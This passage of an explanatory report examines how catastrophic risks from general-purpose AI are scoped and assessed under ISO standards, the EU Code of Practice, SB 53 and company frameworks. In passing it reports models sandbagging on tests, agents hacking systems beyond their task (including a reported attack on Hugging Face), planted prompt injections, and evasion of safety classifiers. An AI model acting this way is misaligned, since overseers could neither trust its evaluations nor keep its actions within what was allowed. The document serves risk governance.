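# Scope and evidence in assessing catastrophic risks from general-purpose AI

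## What does a risk assessment of general-purpose AI involve?

General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform many different tasks, including tasks their developers did not plan for. Familiar examples are the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. A risk assessment is a structured attempt to work out what harm such a system could cause, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be, in order to decide whether to release, restrict or withhold the system. Developers do most of the assessment because they have the model and the test results. Regulators, outside evaluators and academics check it and sometimes do parts of it themselves.

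Most of the risk assessment procedure comes from older industries. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and manufacturers of medical devices have long had to show that a product is safe enough before anyone uses it, and standards bodies have turned that experience into written guidance. AI developers have borrowed some of this guidance, but parts of it fit their products badly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) goes through the procedure stage by stage and lists the problems ("frontier AI" is its term for general-purpose systems). It sorts them by whether the science is unsettled, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or people agree on what to do but fail to do it. It proposes no solutions, and it warns that an area may have few listed problems because researchers have hardly studied it.

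### What the words mean

Safety engineers use "risk" to mean the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it this way, as does the EU's AI Act. ISO's general standard for organisations, ISO 31000 (*Risk management*, 2018), defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. Under that definition, a company that might miss its sales target faces a risk. The narrower definition is the useful one for deaths and injuries, so Ziosi and colleagues give Guide 51 priority on content, though they take their stages from ISO 31000.

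A rare catastrophe and a more common accident can have the same expected harm, calculated as severity times likelihood, but the catastrophe's likelihood is much harder to check against experience. Suppose one accident kills one person and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year, while another kills 10,000 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in a million. Each causes 0.01 expected deaths a year. Over a century, the chance of seeing the first at least once is about 63%, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for the second. A century without either accident would therefore be some evidence that the first likelihood estimate was too high, but almost no evidence that the second was.

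A simplified example from Ziosi and colleagues illustrates the other terms. A criminal group with moderate resources attacks small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The group uses AI to collect email addresses, write the malicious code and compose convincing messages. The model's ability to write code and text is a *risk source*, which ISO defines as anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with something else. A *hazard*, such as high voltage or a pathogen, is a risk source with a property or condition that does harm once something triggers it. Many of the things that worry people about AI, such as a badly specified objective or confusion over who has authority to shut a system down, are not hazards in this sense because they have no inherently harmful property.

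The *event* occurs when an employee opens the message and the malware runs, and the *consequences* are the money and data the firm loses. The whole chain is a *scenario*. A *control* is anything that maintains or changes the risk, such as a filter that stops the model from writing malware, or a backup the firm keeps offline. ISO notes that controls may not always have their intended effect. The *residual risk* is the risk that remains once the controls are in place, and a release decision should be based on it.

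ISO also deliberately uses "likelihood" in a broad sense. The term covers measured frequencies, probabilities judged by experts, and descriptions in ordinary words such as "unlikely", which don't require any measurement.

### The five stages

The process in ISO 31000, which is being revised for a third edition, has five stages: define the scope, context and criteria, then identify, analyse, evaluate and treat the risks. Ziosi and colleagues call the first stage "planning". They call the last "mitigation", because ISO's "treatment" also includes transferring or accepting a risk, which do not reduce the harm. ISO uses "risk assessment" for the middle three stages only, but planning still belongs in any account of it because decisions made at that stage limit what the assessors can find later.

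In planning, assessors define the scope: which system, uses, users and bystanders to consider, and the boundary between the system and its surroundings. They also decide how much risk they will accept, and should do so before they know the results. Other industries have set numerical criteria. In US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger specified safeguards once a model reaches them. These thresholds do not specify the probability of harm.

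Risk identification is the search for risk sources, events, existing controls and consequences. IEC 31010, a catalogue of assessment techniques, describes several methods. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process to find how it could depart from the design, such as by having no coolant or more pressure. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers split a system into elements and work out how each could fail and what would follow. A fishbone diagram traces a bad outcome back to its possible causes. Assessors record the findings in a risk register, ideally with the assumptions behind each entry.

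Information gathering falls mainly in the analysis stage. Ziosi and colleagues divide it into what a developer learns from its own tests and what it learns from outside, through independent testing and data on how people use the system after release. Analysts then combine this information into a level of risk. In nuclear power, they draw fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to its root causes, and event trees, which follow an initiating event forward to its possible outcomes. Some information gathering happens earlier, because identifying risks requires reading about past incidents or talking to specialists. Many of the IEC 31010 techniques are used for both identification and analysis.

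The next step, risk evaluation, is to compare the estimated risk with the criteria from the planning stage. The term can be confusing because in AI an "evaluation" usually means a test of a model, which is part of analysis. If the risk is too high, mitigation follows, and the remaining risk is then assessed. These steps repeat until the risk is acceptable.

ISO and IEC also have guidance specific to AI, ISO/IEC 23894 (2023). It keeps the general process, adds risk sources typical of AI, such as a complex environment or a lack of transparency, and recommends identifying possible events through incident reports on similar systems, usability studies and expert interviews. But Ziosi and colleagues interpret this standard and related ones as primarily addressing narrow AI, meaning systems for one kind of job, and say they were largely written before general-purpose models arrived.

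### Where a general-purpose model breaks the pattern

An engineer assessing a hydraulic pump for an airliner knows what the pump is for and what loads it will bear. Pumps of the same design may have flown for years, and operators have counted the failures. Nobody can confirm a rate of one failure per billion flight-hours by waiting, because a fleet would have to fly a billion hours to expect a single failure. The engineer instead calculates such a rate by combining rates that people can observe. To use invented numbers, if each of two independent hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 flight-hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation depends heavily on the systems being independent (one fire could disable both), but its inputs are counts of actual failures.

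A newly trained general-purpose model has no single intended use, which makes established methods of risk assessment harder to apply. A HAZOP (hazard and operability study) team looks for departures from design intent, and a language model has hardly any design intent to depart from. The same model drafts letters, repairs software and answers medical questions, and other companies fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) for purposes its developer may never hear about. Planning under ISO/IEC Guide 51 begins from the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For general-purpose AI, Ziosi and colleagues find that frameworks for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A firm that adapts a model and sells the result is also both a user and a maker, and no standard method exists for recording who in the supply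 chain depends on whom.

General-purpose AI also changes faster than a pump, which will be the same machine in five years apart from some wear. Developers update a model within months, and even an unchanged model can do more when somebody gives it better tools, more attempts or more computing power per answer. Ziosi and colleagues point out that tests often allow a model less of all three than later users will have, so a result can understate what people do with the model months later. Unlike pumps, models can also distort the measurement by recognising a test and performing below their ability.

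The gravest difficulty, to my reader's likely surprise or not, is the empty record.

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the size these assessments are meant to prevent, so assessors have no past cases from which to calculate how often one occurs, or how often most of the events leading to it occur. Some risks have more relevant data than others. Criminals used ransomware long before they had AI, so an analyst can start from past attacks and estimate what AI changes. There are no relevant historical data on loss of control over an AI system. Many AI safeguards are also new and have no sustained record in real use, whereas engineers in older industries know from experience how often a given safeguard fails.

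The five stages still apply. Assessors have to define what they are assessing, look for ways it could cause harm and compare the result with a limit. The gap is mostly in the input to the analysis stage, where they need other evidence in place of a failure record.

### The evidence under the EU Code of Practice

The fullest official list of such evidence is in the European General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, that helps developers comply with the AI Act. It came out on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board have since confirmed that it is adequate for that purpose. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter concerns the few developers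 whose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission starts enforcing the underlying rules.

The safety process in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, has four steps. The developer identifies the systemic risks, some of them from a fixed list; analyses each one; decides whether the risks are acceptable; and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. The process has no separate step for ISO's planning stage, and the criteria from that stage go into a standing document, the developer's safety and security framework. A developer must complete the full process at least before it puts a model on the market, and run lighter tests along the way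 at chosen trigger points, such as a given amount of training computation. Signatories also describe how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and review the framework at least once a year after release, which suggests that the drafters expected rapid change.

Analysis begins with "model-independent information", meaning evidence that is not tied to one model and can inform the assessment of several. Measure 3.1 lists eight kinds as examples, from web searches to public consultations. Signatories choose the breadth and depth to suit the risk, so they need not use all eight every time. One of the eight, a review of training data for signs of tampering, looks like evidence about a particular model.

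The next step is model evaluation, under Measure 3.2. Developers test what the model can do, what it tends to do, what its tools and access make possible, and what effects it has. The methods range from question sets and simulated attacks to human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. Samwald and colleagues also require open-ended testing, which may catch behaviour that nobody thought to look for, and they want the model-independent information to shape the tests. For example, if the literature shows that an attack usually fails at one difficult step, a test of the easy steps reveals little about the danger.

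In risk modelling, under Measure 3.3, the developer takes the scenarios from the identification step and specifies the pathways by which the harm could come about. This organises existing observations and shows which steps lack them, but produces no new ones. The developer then estimates the probability and severity of the harm, using a number, a range or a word such as "moderate".

Post-market monitoring, under Measure 3.5, continues for as long as the model is on the market. Developers can collect user feedback, pay people who find flaws, and watch public forums and known malware for patterns of use. They must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This access is not required if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one the developers have already assessed.

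Ziosi and colleagues document the weaknesses of incident data, evaluations, risk modelling and monitoring. Most of the weaknesses given below for the other sources are inferences from how each method works.

| Source | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Web searches | What people are visibly doing or attempting with AI | Careful offenders leave few public traces |
| Literature reviews | What a given harm requires, and what earlier studies found | Studies often concern older models |
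| Market analyses | What other available models can already do | Comparison with rivals can hide a rise in risk across the whole market |
| Reviews of training data | Signs of poisoning or tampering | Clean data do not guarantee safe behaviour |
| Incident data | That a kind of harm can happen, and how | Voluntary reports favour events that drew publicity |
| Forecasts of general trends | Where computing power, data and algorithms are heading | A trend in inputs is several steps away from a harm |
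| Expert interviews and panels | Informed judgement where data are missing | Researchers have barely studied its limits for AI |
| Public interviews, surveys and consultations | Effects on people whom developers may overlook | People can report only the effects they notice |
| Model evaluations | What a model can do, or tends to do, under test | Tests can miss abilities and do not measure harm in the world |
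| Risk modelling | How causes could combine into harm | A model can omit pathways, and data for many steps are sparse |
| Post-market monitoring | How people use the model, and with what results | Data are patchy and arrive only after release |

The last row creates a problem of timing, because a developer deciding on a first release has no monitoring data on the new model. It can use data on similar models, and Samwald and colleagues tell signatories to take such data into account. But the less similar the models are, the weaker the inference, and a new model is most worrying where it differs from the old ones. To address this, the Code requires the developer to repeat the full process if the grounds for calling the risk acceptable cease to hold or if the model's use changes materially.

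## What exactly is being assessed?

A developer has to decide what counts as the model before it can tell whether the model's use has changed enough to need a new assessment. "The model" could mean one file of trained parameters, the product a customer opens, several thousand copies working on one job, or everything the company does with all its models. Each definition covers some ways of causing harm and omits others, so two careful teams can examine the same model and disagree about how dangerous it is.

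### The model and what surrounds it

A bare model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer has adjusted through training. It takes in text or images and produces text. A product adds standing instructions, filters, and tools such as a web browser or a terminal for running code. *Scaffolding* is the software that connects the model to its tools. If the scaffolding returns the result of each action to the model, which then chooses the next action, the product is an *agent*.

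Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model would help someone break into a company's network, and assesses it first as a chatbot. The model explains a known weakness in a mail server and writes a program to exploit it, which works about one time in twenty. The user has to find a vulnerable server, run the program, make sense of the error and come back for a correction. The assessors conclude that the chatbot saves some time for experts, who needed little help anyway, and does little for novices, who tend to get stuck on these steps.

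Now they give the same model, with identical weights, a terminal and internet access. The agent runs its own program, reads the error and tries again. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, fifty attempts would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model often repeats its mistakes, so the true figure would probably be lower. The novice no longer needs most of the missing skills. The agent also introduces two scenarios that didn't apply to the chatbot. An outsider can plant instructions on a web page for the agent to read. The agent can also break into a system that nobody asked it to touch because this helps with its task, even if nobody has bad intentions. Different safeguards matter too, since a filter on a chatbot's answers does not limit which servers an agent can reach.

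OpenAI had a similar problem with a model trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests. It explains that the persistence that lets such a model solve hard problems also gives it more chances to do something unwanted.

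Safeguards can change the result as much as tools can. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on tests of skills such as developing exploits. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers (programs that screen what passes through the model) detect cyber work and hand it to Opus 4.8. That result describes Fable 5 with its safeguards working, so it doesn't show what happens when a user gets past the classifiers.

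The Code's safety chapter applies to models, not to the systems that companies build from them, so it could have excluded agents. Samwald and colleagues' definitions mostly prevent this. In their glossary, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. They also want tests to match the scaffolding and tools of the expected use, including in products the developer is only considering, so a developer that plans to sell an agent can't rely on a chatbot assessment.

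Large numbers of agents create a problem that a test of one agent won't reveal. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent does something seriously harmful once in a million tasks. A tester who runs 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing no harmful event, while a company that runs ten million tasks a day should expect ten a day. Copies also share their weights, so a situation that misleads one is likely to mislead the rest. We therefore can't assume that copies will rarely fail together, as we can with two independent hydraulic systems. Samwald and colleagues list agents running in parallel, interaction with other AI systems and collusion between models among the possible sources of risk.

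Anthropic has widened its risk assessments from a single model to the whole company. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) assessed the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4 taking misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against what the developer and users intend. A later Risk Report evaluates the company's "AI systems" together. This wider scope can include older models still on sale and the company's own use of AI, but readers can't tell from a company-wide verdict which model to hold back.

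### When assessment begins

Early practice centred on public release. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), a paper that OpenAI published on its site, gives three reasons why the most capable models are hard to regulate. Two are that misuse of a deployed model is hard to prevent and that its capabilities are hard to keep from spreading. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also applies its main controls at release. OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. It also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, but only at the next level, "Critical".

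A release gate makes sense if the danger is misuse by customers, because they can't misuse a model they don't have access to. It protects less against theft of the weights before launch, or against harm by an agent inside the developer's own systems. A model may also behave worse in training than after release because its safety training may be incomplete, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) points out. After OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the company acknowledged that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

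Samwald and colleagues had put the wider boundary into the Code a year before. Signatories assess risk continuously "along the entire model lifecycle", before and after a model reaches the market. They also agree to proceed with developing, using or selling a model only if they find the risks acceptable, and "use" includes the developer's own. But they still don't have to complete the full assessment, or report on it to the EU's AI Office, until the market launch. On a plain reading, a company that keeps a model for itself never faces that deadline, though it must still assess the model's risks continuously.

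Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and has a section on how it covers unreleased models. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company still uses Model 2 heavily for coding and agentic work. In the Risk Report, Anthropic treats internal and external use separately, and judges a catastrophe from known misalignment to be more likely through internal use, which an assessment tied to release would have left out. The report also looks beyond the company. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that two of its eight pathways to catastrophe run through other AI organisations and major governments.

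An assessment with a company-wide scope can still miss some uses of a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's contractor feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. The Russian outlet iXBT reports in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) that there were about 50,000 contractors and that Anthropic's February report had not treated these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clear malicious use. Contractors are neither customers nor staff, so an assessment divided into external and internal use can easily overlook them.

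By November 2026, OpenAI was describing three stages in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, it contains models in sandboxes, which are computing environments closed off from other systems. During internal deployment, it tests alignment and closely monitors behaviour. During external deployment, it has to protect against misuse and misalignment at scale. An assessment centred on release misses internal deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that employees can connect a model to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure during this stage. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring, so good results from a sandbox are weak evidence about internal deployment.

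Coverage is still piecemeal. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines leave out internal and external deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with models covered by the AI Act, depends on legal thresholds for training computation. The company's Preparedness Framework does not, and may define catastrophic risk differently. A model could therefore fall under one framework but not the other.

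### Misuse, modification and open weights

Almost any misuse of a general-purpose model is imaginable, so its developer has to decide which misuses are reasonably foreseeable. One practical way to decide is to describe the misuser's skill, time, money and access to equipment. Samwald and colleagues do this for theft of a model, defining an outside attacker without state backing as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure of their own. They are less specific about misuse. Testers must get at least as much out of a model as the relevant misusers could, but the developer's scenarios determine who those misusers are.

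The choice of which misusers to consider can determine an assessment's result. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, though it found this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. An assessment limited to lone novices would not have covered that risk. Developers have some reason to keep the list of misusers short, because each addition means more work. Ziosi and colleagues list incentives as an open problem and warn that companies may game legal categories to reduce their obligations.

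Other companies also change a model after its developer has assessed it. Suppose a software firm licenses a model, trains it further on maintenance records and connects it to a factory's controls. The developer tested the model without the controls, and the software firm assumes those tests showed it was safe, so nobody has tested the combination. Ziosi and colleagues call such integration points blind spots, and mention proposals for an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in a product. The Code asks developers to document how their model fits into other systems, but only as far as they know.

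A developer can examine the abilities it built into a model and those that modest further training would bring out, but not products it doesn't know about. The firm that adapts the model is left to assess the tools and permissions it adds. Under the Code, access to new tools, further training and more computing power per answer are grounds for updating the assessment if they materially change what the model can do.

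With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, this division of labour mostly fails. Users can run the model on their own computers, train away its refusals and connect it to any tools they like, and the developer sees none of this. The Code lists withdrawal and recall among the responses to unacceptable risk, but neither would remove the copies people already have. The assessment before release therefore has to cover the versions that outsiders could plausibly make, including versions with better tools than anyone has at release.

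### The choice of baseline

Assessors must also decide what to compare the model with. Ransomware attacks did not begin with AI, for example, so a new model isn't to blame for every one that follows its release. *Marginal risk* is the difference between the risk with a given model and the risk in a chosen baseline situation without it:

$$\text{marginal risk} = R_{\text{with model}} - R_{\text{baseline}}$$

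Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use very different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models, and competitors' models. A related principle in European transport regulation, GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the state of the art.

The case for assessing marginal risk is that it matches the decision a developer faces. If people can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere, withholding a model deprives its users of the benefits and prevents little harm. Comparisons are also easier than absolute estimates. Nobody knows how to turn a test score into an expected number of deaths, but a tester who runs two models through the same tasks can often tell which one helps an attacker more. Some errors in the test will also affect both scores equally.

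The marginal risk from each release can look small while the total risk climbs. If the risk in the world before AI is set at 100 and five successive releases each add 10% to the level before them, the total reaches about 161.

| Release | Risk level (before AI = 100) | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the world before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110.0 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 121.0 | 10% | 21% |
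| Third | 133.1 | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 146.4 | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 161.1 | 10% | 61% |

All five models pass a rule that lets each add up to 10% to the previous level of risk, but the third fails a rule that caps the total at 25% above the level before AI. After the fifth release, risk is 61% higher than before AI and 10% higher than after the fourth. If a rival already sells an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards, the fifth release adds about zero risk relative to that model.

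Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it. Competition can make it worse because each company's new model becomes part of its rival's next baseline. Two companies can then raise the risk together while each justifies its own model by comparing it with the other's. A baseline of the world before AI doesn't shift in this way, but it is getting harder to measure, since assessors have to reconstruct how people would do a task without tools they now use every day.

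A rating in words can also stay the same while the risk rises. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Without the comparison, the rating would not have shown the increase. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Developers could reduce the problem by comparing each model's risk with the risk at a fixed date, as well as with its predecessor's, and by setting a limit on the total increase.

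The Code lets developers skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher on light benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must not foresee any materially different scenario. Small increases could still accumulate, but the reference model must itself have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out, with no other reason to doubt its safety. The second option is weaker because an older model need not have had a comparable assessment.

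Open-weight models raise the capabilities available to everyone, and nobody can recall them once they are released. The Code's security rules account for this by exempting a model if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But "inferior" is hard to apply when a model is less capable overall and more capable in one dangerous field.

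Open-weight models are usually assumed to lag behind the best closed ones, and the length of the lag affects what a developer achieves by holding a capability back. If the lag were nine months, restricting access to a new hacking ability would delay its free availability by about nine months. Software makers could use that time to fix the weaknesses the model can find, which might prevent a great deal of harm. The same delay would help less against a biological threat whose countermeasures take years to develop. When the developer of an open-weight model argues that closed models already offer the same abilities, the fair comparison is with the help a misuser can actually get from those models, which may have filters and monitoring that a downloaded copy lacks.

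## Which harms count, and how are risks chosen?

No developer can examine every harm to which a general-purpose model could contribute, so lawmakers and companies set a minimum level of harm and list the risks that assessors must look for. However good their later work is, assessors will not develop scenarios, run tests, make estimates or compare against a baseline for risks outside these limits.

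### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way a company develops, stores, uses or deploys it, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion in property damage or loss (full text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025).

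The harm also has to arise from a single incident, and the model has to contribute to it in one of three ways. It can give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It can act without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it can evade the control of its developer or user.

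The definition in New York's RAISE Act is now almost identical to California's. The act originally used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amendment that replaced it. The final text, in New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has California's threshold, list and exclusions. California's threshold of 50 people doesn't follow from any fact about AI. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at more than 100, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee.

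The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without a numerical threshold for harm. Point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3* describes it as a risk with a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must be able to spread at scale from the developer to the firms that build on its model and their customers. It must also be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. In the Act's introductory notes, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* gives examples that include major accidents, harm to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content.

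Companies also write their own definitions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Definition | People | Money | Single incident? | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53: catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes | Weapons help, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or evading control |
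| New York, RAISE Act as amended: catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California | Yes | Same as California |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(65): systemic risk | No number | No number, but a significant impact on the EU market | No | Any way that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale |
| OpenAI, April 2025: severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated | Any way that passes five tests |

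An attack that killed 300 people could count as a catastrophe under California law but fall well below OpenAI's threshold. Expert surveys use other thresholds, so readers can't compare claims about "catastrophic" risk across documents without checking how each one defines the term.

### What a number leaves out

A numerical threshold for harm is easy to apply after the harm has happened, because people can count the injured even if they disagree about other things. It is less useful beforehand, when the harm is still only a risk. SB 53 requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but gives no probability, so a developer has to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is material. The aviation criterion avoids this problem by specifying an acceptable rate of one failure in a billion flight-hours.

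California's definition produces some odd results near its thresholds. It treats a serious injury the same as a death, so a chemical release that badly injures 60 people and kills nobody can count. An attack that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property does not count, because the casualty and property thresholds apply separately.

The single-incident requirement has a much larger effect because it excludes most slow or diffuse harm. Suppose faulty advice from a model leads to 1,000 separate accidents in a year, each seriously injuring 20 people. The accidents would injure 20,000 people in total, but none would come near the limit. Fraud is harder to classify. If agents tricked 100,000 people out of $20,000 each, they would take $2 billion through theft by false pretence, which is on California's list, but it is unclear from the definitions whether this would count as one incident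 or 100,000.

The list of routes also narrows the definition. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If criminals closely directed a model to disable a hospital network and 60 patients died, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition on a plain reading, even if the criminals could not have done it without the model. SB 53 does cover some smaller events separately, by requiring developers to report any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.

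Under one exclusion in SB 53, a developer may disregard information that a model gives out if the public can already get it in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". The source requirement is well designed because it prevents a company from excusing its model by pointing to a rival's chatbot, and it keeps the baseline of publicly available information from rising each time somebody releases a new model.

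The EU definition can cover slow harm and harm that nobody can express in deaths or dollars, such as damage to an election. But it is vague enough that two developers can sincerely disagree about what is "significant". The Act also has a gap, because it covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. If a cheap, outdated model can screen job applicants unfairly as easily as the newest one can, the harm is arguably not specific to those capabilities, however many applicants lose out.

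### OpenAI's five tests

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced five criteria for deciding whether a risk is worth tracking, all of which the risk must meet.

A risk is *plausible* if OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm. It is *measurable* if OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". It is *severe* if the harm in a plausible account of the threat reaches the level in the table. It is *net new* if the same kind of attacker could not bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with tools from before frontier AI (the framework suggests 2021 as the date). It is *instantaneous or irremediable* if people would feel the harm at once, or if no feasible remedy could stop it.

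Three kinds of capability met the criteria and became Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures these for each deployment the framework covers and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. Another five are Research Categories, which OpenAI studies and reviews but does not track this way. They include nuclear and radiological threats, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, and *sandbagging*, which means performing differently in a test than in real conditions.

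Each criterion has a sensible rationale. A pathway gives evaluators something specific to test for, and the fixed date of 2021 keeps the baseline from shifting, which is a problem in comparisons between rivals. The harm must be instantaneous or irremediable because, if damage builds up slowly and people can undo it, a developer can release the model, watch what happens and make corrections. But this depends on somebody noticing the damage and being willing to act on it, possibly against the developer's commercial interest.

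Requiring all five criteria makes the filter strict. If each criterion wrongly rejected one serious risk in ten, and the errors were independent, only about 59% of serious risks (0.9⁵) would pass all five. The real error rates are unknown, and the errors are probably related, but adding a criterion can only shorten the list.

The blogger Zvi's first objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* is that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. A danger that nobody has named can't pass the framework's tests because nobody has applied them to it.

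On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It did so because of the Hugging Face attack and because it had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability. The most concrete change was a new monitoring system that checks every token (a word or piece of a word) and adds about 20% to the computing cost. This changes how OpenAI watches for a danger it already tracks, but not the criteria for choosing what to track. It is still unclear whether the five tests will survive the rewrite.

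### The Code's open search and fixed list

The EU Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to search for risks themselves. Every signatory must also assess four specified risks, whatever the search finds.

Developers start with five broad types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each type, Samwald and colleagues give examples that developers must draw on, such as risks to privacy, public mental health, the environment and democratic processes, or risks from the concentration of power. Developers then list candidate risks using the literature, incidents and near misses, monitoring of similar models, and relevant publications from the EU's AI Office. Next, they examine the nature and possible sources of each candidate. The Code suggests 37 possible sources to consider, including a model's ability to plan over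 long periods, a tendency to collude with other models, and the number of people who use it.

To count as systemic, a risk must have the three features from the Act: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Speed and irreversibility are only "contributing" characteristics that strengthen the case for including a risk, so a slow and reversible harm can still qualify. OpenAI's framework excludes harms that are both slow and reversible.

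The Code's four fixed risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code therefore requires assessment of nuclear threats, while OpenAI keeps them in a Research Category.

A developer can search openly for risks and still identify very few, because it decides which candidates qualify, and each one it accepts means more work writing scenarios, running tests and estimating the harm. The main check is that the developer must describe its search to the AI Office in the report on each model. Officials can then see whether the developer looked, but it is harder for them to see what it missed. The fixed list limits this problem by requiring the developer to assess a minimum set of risks.

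### Large-scale manipulation under both methods

Suppose a foreign intelligence service creates several million AI personas in the months before a referendum. Each one befriends a single voter, learns what worries her and gradually steers her towards one side.

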